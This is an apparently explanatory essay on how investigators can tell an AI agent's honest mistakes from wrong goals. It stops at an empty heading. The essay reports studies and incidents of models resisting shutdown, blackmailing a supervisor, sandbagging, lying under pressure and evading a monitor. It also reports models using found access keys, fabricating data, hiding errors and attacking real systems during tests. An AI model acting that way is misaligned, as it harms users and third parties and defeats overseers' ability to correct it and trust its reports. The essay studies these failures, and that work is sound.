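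Another commenter distinguished between proving that a program does what its owner wants and proving that it will never harm anything else, a more useful distinction than the one between software and the physical world. The first proof must cover every possible input, which is difficult but feasible with known methods. The second requires a description of everything the program might harm. For example, a program could send a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. No specification could mention that bug in advance, so even a guarantee about software can fail when the software interacts with systems outside the proof.

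In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified software but doubts that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He thinks systems limited to verified tools could not compete with generally capable ones.

The narrower uses are still valuable when deploying an agent. A company could put every deletion through a verified cleanup tool that is confined to one folder and follows links to their real location. If the agent has no other way to change files, this protects files outside that folder whether the agent has made a mistake or is pursuing a wrong goal, because the proof doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do. The company must still have named the right folder in the specification, and the files inside that folder aren't protected.

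## Why behaviour alone does not show which kind of failure occurred

Most of an agent's work is not protected by a verified tool, so when the agent fails, its developer has to decide whether it needs better information or a different goal. The record of its actions does not show which on its own, because behaviour results from a goal combined with a way of pursuing it, and many combinations can produce the same record. For example, someone who walks past a bakery may not want bread, or may want bread but believe the bakery is closed.

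### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. They had human agents in mind, but their proof does not depend on the agent being human.

The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, specifies what it does in every situation. A *reward function*, $R$, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and represents the goal. A *planner*, $p$, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains everything about how the agent pursues a goal, including its false beliefs, biases and lapses of memory. The observer knows the policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it:

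$$p(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any goal, even after seeing what the agent does in every possible situation.

Some of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the agent's behaviour are absurd. In one, the agent's goal is to do exactly what it does. The reward function gives 1 to the action the agent takes and 0 to every other action, and the planner always picks the action with the highest reward. Another pair reverses both parts, so the agent's goal is to avoid what it does, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. In a third, the agent has no goal. Every action gets a reward of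 0, and the planner produces the same policy anyway.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any such program into one that outputs the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs each consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.

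The sensible pair, which matches our own judgement of what the agent wants and where it goes wrong, is probably more complex because it has to specify which of the agent's habits are errors and how large those errors are. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people has to treat this effect as a bias and specify how strong it is for chocolate and for wine.

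Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it, and it could be wrong. The sensible pair might be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics are complicated but may be the shortest account of what happens in the universe. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would rule them out.

Even so, simplicity would not distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the reward function and the planner produces the same behaviour, so an agent that pursues a goal well looks the same as one that pursues the opposite goal equally badly. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the original, because code that picks the lowest score is about as long as code that picks the highest.

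### A deleted database, explained three ways

*Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that, when asked to fix a storage overflow, deletes the production database, which holds a company's live data. The paper counts this as a security violation because permission to free up space does not include permission to destroy the database. That judgement doesn't depend on why the agent deleted the database, but the remedy depends on the reason. The table gives three combinations of goal and belief that would all lead to the same command.

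| Goal | Belief about the database | If a message first tells the agent that the data are live | If the disk has plenty of free space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free up space without losing anything the company needs | It is an abandoned copy | Leaves the database alone | Leaves the database alone |
| Free up space, whatever else is lost | It is live | Deletes it | Leaves the database alone |
| Destroy the database | It is live | Deletes it | Deletes it |

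The agent that takes the database for an abandoned copy is making an honest mistake. The reckless agent, which doesn't care what is lost, and the saboteur, which wants to destroy the database, both have wrong goals. Telling the agent that the data are live would stop only the mistaken one. If the agent had plenty of free space, only the saboteur would still destroy the database.

These predictions also assume that the mistaken agent reads and believes the message, and that the saboteur isn't behaving well because it suspects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that systems with different aims can behave identically in everything a test observes and differently elsewhere. More data from the same kind of test doesn't help, because the agent's response to being tested partly determines what the testers can observe.

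Some honest mistakes are harder to tell apart from wrong goals. As with the penalty for wrong answers, the threshold for acting depends on the stakes. If deleting live data does 1,000 times as much harm as deleting an unneeded folder does good, an agent should delete a folder only when the odds that it is live are below 1 in 1,000. An overconfident agent weighs the harm correctly but underestimates the odds tenfold, so it deletes folders whenever the true odds are below 1 in 100. A careless agent estimates the odds correctly but treats the harm as only 100 times the good, so it deletes folders in exactly the same cases.

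The overconfident agent makes honest mistakes and the careless agent has a wrong goal, but a developer could not tell them apart from a record of their deletions, however long. The developer could instead ask each agent, in a setting where nothing depends on the answer, how likely a folder is to be live. This would work only if the agent answered sincerely and used the same estimate when it acted.

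### What can break the tie

People routinely infer each other's goals and often reach the same conclusions. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot supply them. One is that an agent that does most things competently is not trying to achieve the opposite of what it achieves. This rules out the reversed pairs, but it does not distinguish the overconfident agent from the careless one, since both are competent.

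Developers can also measure what an agent can do. If it correctly identifies live databases in 99 of 100 separate tests, a false belief becomes a less likely explanation for the deletion. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an observer who doesn't know what an agent can do may mistake a lack of ability for the lack of a goal.

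Their own experiments show how far knowing a model's abilities can narrow down the explanations for its behaviour. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, find its way through mazes drawn as text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. It could find its way around, so inability is an unlikely explanation. It may have wrongly believed that it needed the key, or the key may have attracted it for some other reason.

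Varying the situation reveals more about an agent's goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square X in a maze. It may care only about X, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square Y that lies on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to Y when Y is 4 steps away and X is 11, it values Y, and the distances indicate how much.

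Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can work out the whole reward function. The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states through knockout rounds, comparing many pairs of states in each experiment. Then, for each remaining state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the favourite and least favourite states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because the experimenter can do this for all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 experiments are enough.

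Even then, no experiment can rule out the possibility that an agent has no goal. An agent that cares about nothing may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do.

The proof also assumes that the agent always acts optimally for its reward, so it rules out mistakes from the start. Under that assumption, an agent that walked to Y because it mistook Y for X would appear to value Y. Arghal and colleagues think that Amin and Singh's assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's picture of the world and the real world strictly limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals. Experiments on language models therefore have to vary what the agent believes as well as what it can gain.

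### Looking inside the agent

Two agents may behave the same way for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and when Bob bets confidently, she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

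If Alice were a program, her code could show which kind of failure occurred. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But a reader would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented that chance, and a language model doesn't even have named variables inside it.

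In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure gpt-oss-20b's beliefs and preferences separately, again in a maze with a key and a door. They trained small classifiers to read the model's estimate of its position from its internal activity, and inferred its preferences from its moves. A bad move could then come from a wrong belief, a wrong preference or a failure to act correctly on either. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Asking an agent what it believes may therefore not reveal why it acted.

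Across 3,194 decisions, the model's actions fitted its measured beliefs and preferences better after it had reasoned than before. The classifiers showed no improvement in the accuracy of its beliefs. They placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before it reasoned and 60.8% afterwards. This suggests that some failures occur when the model turns its beliefs into actions. In the terminology used here, these would be honest mistakes, because the agent lacked skill.

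The preference measurements are much weaker evidence. The inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. To infer preferences, Okcu and colleagues had to assume that the model was more likely to make moves that led to squares it preferred. That is an assumption about the planner, so the theorem still applied even though they had looked inside the model.

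### What remains undetermined, and when it matters

If two explanations predict the same behaviour from an agent in every possible situation, anyone who only wants to predict the agent can use either. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against the angels, but physicists can ignore them without making worse predictions.

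The goal behind a behaviour matters because people act on what they think it is. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. They may like it, or they may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it. Someone trying to help should make them coffee in the first case and help them cut down in the second, even if both explanations predict the same number of cups.

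A developer who wants to fix an agent faces the same problem. The policy in the theorem specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet, but not what it would do if the agent itself were changed. Suppose the developer trains the overconfident and careless agents to estimate odds accurately. The overconfident agent will become ten times as cautious, but the careless agent will keep deleting the same folders, because its estimates were already right. Whether the training works therefore depends on a difference between the agents that no record of their deletions could reveal.

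### Whether language models have goals at all

Some people regard talk about a model's goals as only a convenient description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this view precise in what he called the *intentional stance*, according to which a system has a belief or goal to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief or goal predicts its behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this approach in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They note that programmers already do the same when they say a model "thinks" a project uses one tool although it uses another, and fix the problem by correcting the model.

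The stance is harder to apply to language models than to animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we often know neither its goals nor its beliefs. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the wording of a prompt, and it may be playing a role that the prompt seems to call for. Smith and colleagues accept that several descriptions may predict the same behaviour and that there may be no fact about which is correct. They give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home, when there may be no answer to whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

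But many competing descriptions do predict different behaviour, and then we can use evidence to choose between them. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, learned habit is the better explanation.

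They discuss a similar puzzle about a model trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been planning to evade the monitor, or it may have had a reflex to describe some nationalities more harshly. A model that believed the monitor was off would have no reason to hide the bias if it had been planning, but would probably write the same summaries as before if it had a reflex.

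Someone who dislikes the word "goal" can restate most of the distinction between mistakes and wrong goals without it. For example, calling the agent that deleted the database "mistaken" instead of "reckless" implies that it would have stopped if it had known the data were live. That can be true or false whether or not the agent has anything like a human desire.

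## Experiments that tell a mistake from a wrong goal

To find out whether an agent would have spared the data if it had known they were live, an investigator can run it again with that knowledge and everything else unchanged. An honest mistake and a wrong goal should produce different results at each of the seven steps below, but other causes can sometimes produce the same results.

Agents vary from run to run, so testing a change takes many reruns. Suppose an agent deletes a live folder in 10% of its runs. Even if a change makes no difference, the agent has a 73% chance of leaving the folder alone three times in a row, but only a 4% chance of doing so 30 times in a row. Thirty clean reruns are fairly good evidence that the change mattered. Rarer failures require far more reruns. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something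 that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 of the real coding tasks OpenAI sampled. If a failure occurs in one run in 400, it takes about 1,200 clean reruns to show with 95% confidence that a change has reduced it.

### 1. Check that the task was possible and the instructions clear

An agent that is trying to help may still do something its user dislikes if its instructions conflict or its task has no solution. That failure should disappear once someone fixes the task or explains which instruction matters more, while an agent with a wrong goal should keep failing after either change.

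In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models resisted shutdown. While working through a series of maths problems, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when it was instructed to allow a shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for the cause by running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, 2025). The model had to collect several problems and submit all its answers at the end. After its third request for a problem, a message warned that the next request would shut down the machine before the model could submit anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if it made that request immediately, so even saving its work first counted as resistance. They ran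 each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions also tell the model to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above everything else and tell the model to keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

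OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. Gemini's chain of thought suggests that it was often confused about what the user wanted. In a third of the runs where it resisted under the original instructions, its chain of thought raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

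Explicit instructions worked less consistently when Palisade's researchers tested them on more models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding the instruction reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instructions said to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when they put allowing shutdown above all other instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own test and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models, and that the task involved no significant harm.

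These experiments are good evidence against a strong survival drive, because such a drive should also make a model resist shutdown after it has submitted its answers. They are weaker evidence that the models were making honest mistakes. A model that gave too much weight to finishing would also comply once it had finished, and Palisade's researchers attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks. That explanation fits Grok 4 better than ambiguous instructions do, since telling it directly that shutdown mattered more than the task made little difference.

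Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post also disputed how much a clear instruction proves. One argued that shutdown would stop an agent from finishing almost any task, so an agent that reasons well will tend to avoid it unless told not to. The commenter added that such an instruction suppresses one behaviour without changing the reasoning behind it, and that developers cannot list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that the problem is much easier to manage if people can give a model overriding constraints in plain language. The researcher also doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have been enough in this test, because the model didn't know what the user intended.

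An investigator should try clarifying what the user wants without mentioning the behaviour that went wrong. If the failure stops only when the instructions forbid it by name, the agent may still have a wrong goal.

### 2. Check whether the model can do the right thing

If an agent deleted a live database because it couldn't recognise one, it should also fail when someone shows it the database and asks what it is. If it answers correctly, a wrong goal becomes a more likely explanation for the deletion.

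But a direct question is usually easier than the original task. An agent may recognise a live database when it has nothing else to do, yet overlook the same signs after hours of work. It may also know the right answer and fail to use it, like the model in the maze that reported a wall and walked into it. A fairer check is to ask the model the question just before the point in the task where it failed.

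Failing the direct test can also mislead, because a model may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Researchers at Anthropic describe a setting in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions if the prompt implies that the user intends to misuse the answers. An investigator who tested the model only in that setting would wrongly conclude that it didn't know them. Testing in several settings helps, including some in which the model has no apparent reason to hide what it knows, because reliable success in any one of them shows that the model has the ability. A model that fails repeatedly may still have it.

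### 3. Correct the suspected false belief

Suppose the investigator thinks an agent deleted a live folder because it mistook the folder for an old copy. They can cut off the transcript of the failure just before the deletion, add a message that the folder is live, and let the model continue many times. This is an example of *resampling*, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a past transcript. A mistaken agent should now leave the folder alone, while an agent that doesn't care what it destroys should delete it anyway.

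The message may change the agent's behavior for reasons other than the information it contains. Any interruption might make the agent more careful, and the agent may treat "this folder is live" as an order not to delete it. A second set of reruns with an irrelevant message of similar length shows how much of the change comes from the interruption alone.

An experiment should also correct one thing at a time. In the shutdown test, Gemini sometimes made no request at all because it thought doing nothing was the way to accept a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda corrected this belief by telling it to keep requesting tasks, but the same instructions also gave shutdown priority over everything else, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

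An agent that spares a folder it knows to be live may still have a wrong goal. The careless agent described earlier gives too little weight to the loss of live data, but it will still spare such a folder. The overconfident agent, which only underestimates the odds that a folder is live, will do the same.

The investigator can tell the overconfident agent from the careless one by giving them the odds instead of the answer. Suppose a message says that one in 200 folders of this kind is live. The overconfident agent should delete only if the odds are below one in 1,000, so it will stop. The careless agent deletes whenever the odds are below one in 100, so it will continue. The test works only if both agents believe the message.

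Models don't always believe what an experimenter tells them. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, which a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes, the emails said the replacement model had the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some distrusted the claim about the replacement, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the set-up. Asking the model what it believes about the replacement would help, though the answer might not be sincere.

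### 4. Keep the belief fixed and change what the model gains

An agent that honestly mistakes a live folder for an old copy has no reason to make that mistake more often when deleting the folder would raise its score. If the agent deletes live folders more often as the reward for doing so grows, and its beliefs have not changed, the reward is probably part of the cause.

Changing only the reward is difficult. A prompt that offers a bonus for finishing early also suggests that the user cares about speed, so a helpful agent might hurry and make more honest mistakes.

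Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied changes of this kind on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They argue that changes in behaviour are more informative than raw rates. For example, a new model may interfere with shutdown less often than an older one because it cares less about surviving, or because it is less willing to interfere with any process people have set up. Comparing how the model behaves when interference would work with how it behaves when interference would be futile helps to show which explanation is right.

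The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could act against people's wishes. In one, the model sorts email and can file a security alert about an AI system as spam. In another, an employee asks the model to send an urgent objection to a purchase, and the model can fail to send it. The researchers call such behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than misaligned because it often has plausible explanations other than misalignment.

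They varied 12 features of these workplaces independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that chooses its actions to advance a goal:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal
- whether the model's goal conflicts with what people want
- whether the model faces replacement or some other threat
- whether a person will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything
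- whether its reasoning is private

The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label under which the model wrote its reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12})$$

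$P$ is the chance of unsanctioned behaviour, $b$ is a baseline for each model and workplace, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a rise in $P$ from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what all 12 factors together could explain, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. Their share did not clearly grow or shrink as models became more capable. Goals and goal conflicts had the most consistent effects. When either made a clear difference, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything mattered little, which is some evidence that the models were not choosing their actions mainly for their consequences. But this information was often subtle. In the purchase example, the model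 had to notice from a calendar that the employee would meet the recipient later that day anyway.

This does not mean that wrong goals caused half of the unsanctioned behaviour, because a model that pursues a goal written in its instructions may be trying to do what its operator wants. In the purchase example, Claude 4.5 models almost never held back the email unless there was a goal conflict. The transcripts showed that they often held it back to check with the employee first, which may be a sensible response to a disagreement at work, although the pattern looks suspicious.

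Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to adjust the workplaces until it appeared. Adjustments like this can bias the results, which is a problem in many such experiments. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, misbehaviour will probably fall when they remove the threat, even if the threat had no effect. This is because they selected a scenario that happened to produce a high rate with the threat present. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues made their adjustments using random models and random combinations of factors.

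The experiments could not keep the models' beliefs completely fixed. Claude 4.5 models often said they suspected they were being tested, and some of the factors changed how often they said so. A factor could therefore affect behaviour by changing what a model stood to gain or by making it suspicious.

### 5. See which way the errors fall

Honest mistakes should sometimes raise an agent's score and sometimes lower it, but if an agent is pursuing the score, most of its errors should raise it. Suppose an investigator finds 20 errors in an agent's reports of its own results, and 17 of them make the results look better. If each error were equally likely to make the results look better or worse, the chance of at least 17 making them look better would be about 0.13%.

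But honest errors can also mostly favour the agent, because it is more likely to find the ones that lower its score. A programmer looks for a bug when a test fails but usually moves on when it passes. Suppose an agent makes equal numbers of both kinds of error, fixes 80% of those that lower its score and never notices those that raise it. Five out of six remaining errors will then favour the agent, or about 17 in a sample of 20, the same number that looked suspicious. The investigator should therefore count errors in the agent's first attempts, before it has seen any test results.

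The way people collect errors can create the same illusion. METR normally counts runs in which a model breaks the rules as failures. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours by this method, and more than 270 hours when those runs were counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. The gap shows that breaking the rules could greatly help the model, but not that its errors generally favoured its score, because reviewers who search for cheating will mostly find errors that help. They would also need to count the times the model misread a rule and made its own task harder.

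### 6. Compare what it says with and without pressure

A model that says something false may believe it. If so, it should give the same answer when nothing is at stake. If it gives the false answer only under pressure and the right one otherwise, lack of knowledge cannot explain the false answer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it makes a statement it doesn't believe so that someone else will believe it. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that says 5% because it believes that figure is inaccurate but honest. If it believes the correct figure but says 5% to please an employer, it is lying. Many earlier tests of "honesty" would have marked both answers wrong without distinguishing between them.

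The benchmark contains about 1,500 examples. Each has a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to make a false statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses MASK, lists six types. These try to get the model to deny well-known facts, deny facts in its private instructions, defend an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a misleading draft, or produce disinformation.

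Ren and colleagues asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way to find out what it believed. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no clear belief and did not count its statement as a lie. Another model extracted the claim from each answer, and a program compared the claims. People who labelled 150 examples agreed with this automatic process 86.4% of the time.

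Ten leading models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. None was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many answers were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of that fall may come from the scoring. Larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, and a model without a consistent answer cannot count as lying. A small model may therefore get a better honesty score partly because it knows less. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, but researchers still use the method. Anthropic, for example, adapted MASK as one of five settings for comparing ways to detect lies and make models more honest.

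As a check, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's answers with a question meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role. The model's reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

A model can lie on MASK without having a goal that its operator would reject. In some examples, the operator's instructions encourage the lie, so the model may be misleading its reader because it is obeying the operator. It may also be treating the task as role-play. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, the honesty scores of two older Llama models rose by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, but both still lied. An investigator should check who gave the instructions that encouraged the lie before deciding whose wishes the model ignored.

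### 7. See whether it reports the error

An agent that has made an honest mistake should report it once it notices, because its user would want to know, while an agent with a wrong goal may prefer to hide what it did. Silence is evidence of a wrong goal only if the agent knew that something had gone wrong. A confession isn't conclusive, since a reckless agent may freely admit what it did, and a model may agree with whatever a question implies.

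AISI examined self-reporting in July 2026 as part of *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to reach a goal. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems, within set limits. Another model searched the transcripts for attempts to go beyond those limits. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. The true rates may be higher because the monitoring model could have missed some attempts.

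When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not reliably mention these attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks the models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules in these cases, so what looked like cheating could have been an honest mistake.

The chains of thought settled only some cases. Often a model did not discuss the action. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for these actions. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, which is much stronger evidence of a wrong goal than failing to mention the action afterwards.

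One task was accidentally impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The faulty task explains why the model could not find a legitimate solution, but not why it went so far beyond its limits.

OpenAI has published more direct evidence of concealment. On 16 September 2026, it released six incident reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One concerns the summaries a model writes during long tasks so that it can continue when the text becomes too long to handle at once. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes included instructions to itself in these summaries to hide mistakes. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, one agent could not find some historical data, so it proposed making up plausible values and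 telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected such concealment in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's.

The model may have failed to find the data simply because it lacked information, but its plan to hide the failure was not an honest mistake. Investigators therefore need to classify each part of an incident separately. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* reports that OpenAI thinks misleading answers earned higher rewards during training. If so, the concealment resulted from reward hacking.

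ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another model that also went from failing at a task to deceiving the user. While looking for earnings figures, the model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested.

The other reports are harder to classify. In 27 summaries, an unreleased model inserted instructions unrelated to its task, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found no obvious way this would have increased the model's reward, so a wrong goal need not produce errors that favour the score. In another case, agents working on a spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they shared them through a public website, although the task allowed only local files. OpenAI found that a faulty file set-up had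 contributed and fixed it. The agents may have been trying to help when they broke the rule.

OpenAI warns that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. It chose which cases to publish, and the percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from training, not from ordinary use.

### Combining the results

Most of these results make one explanation more likely without proving it. Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. Let $W$ mean that the failure came from a wrong goal, $H$ that it was an honest mistake, and $A$ and $B$ two test results. Then

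$$\frac{P(W\mid A,B)}{P(H\mid A,B)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(A\mid W)}{P(A\mid H)}\times\frac{P(B\mid A,W)}{P(B\mid A,H)}$$

Suppose an agent has deleted a live folder, and an investigator starts with a 20% probability that it has a wrong goal, which is odds of 1 to 4. They rerun the agent with a message saying the folder is live, and it deletes the folder again. They judge that this would happen 60% of the time with a wrong goal and 15% of the time with an honest mistake, since an honest agent might overlook the message. The result is four times as likely with a wrong goal, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

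The agent then leaves the deletion out of its final report. The investigator expects this 50% of the time from an agent with a wrong goal and 10% of the time from an honest one. If the two results are independent, the odds of a wrong goal rise by another factor of five, to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

But the two results are probably not independent. An honest agent that overlooked the message still doesn't know that it deleted anything important, so it has nothing to report. Among honest agents that delete the folder despite the message, perhaps 40% would leave the deletion out, not 10%. The second result is then only 1.25 times as likely with a wrong goal as with an honest mistake, and the probability of a wrong goal rises from 50% to 56%. If every agent that deleted the folder despite the message also left the deletion out, under either explanation, the probability would stay at 50%.

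The starting probability matters as well. If it were 2% instead of 20%, even two independent results of this strength would raise it only to 29%. The other probabilities are also guesses unless the investigator can measure them, for example by running the same tests on models with known faults, such as the ones Anthropic trained to lie, and on models that have only been given false information.

The best second test would not fail for the same reason as the first. Here the investigator could ask the agent, before it writes its report, whether the folder was live. If the agent says yes and still leaves the deletion out of the report, it cannot have overlooked the message, and the omission is much stronger evidence of a wrong goal.

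## A worked investigation: Claude's attacks on real systems during tests in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading and attributed the attacks partly to misalignment.

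All the tests were "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open. The instructions also didn't define which systems were in scope. As is standard in such tests, Claude ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

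While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it did | What it said about its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and entered a security company's live database | The whole internet was simulated | It ran out of time |
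| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The internet was a replica, and nearby systems belonged to the exercise | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company's web application, and downloaded and altered user data | The company was real but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's details | The machine was part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

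### The July diagnosis

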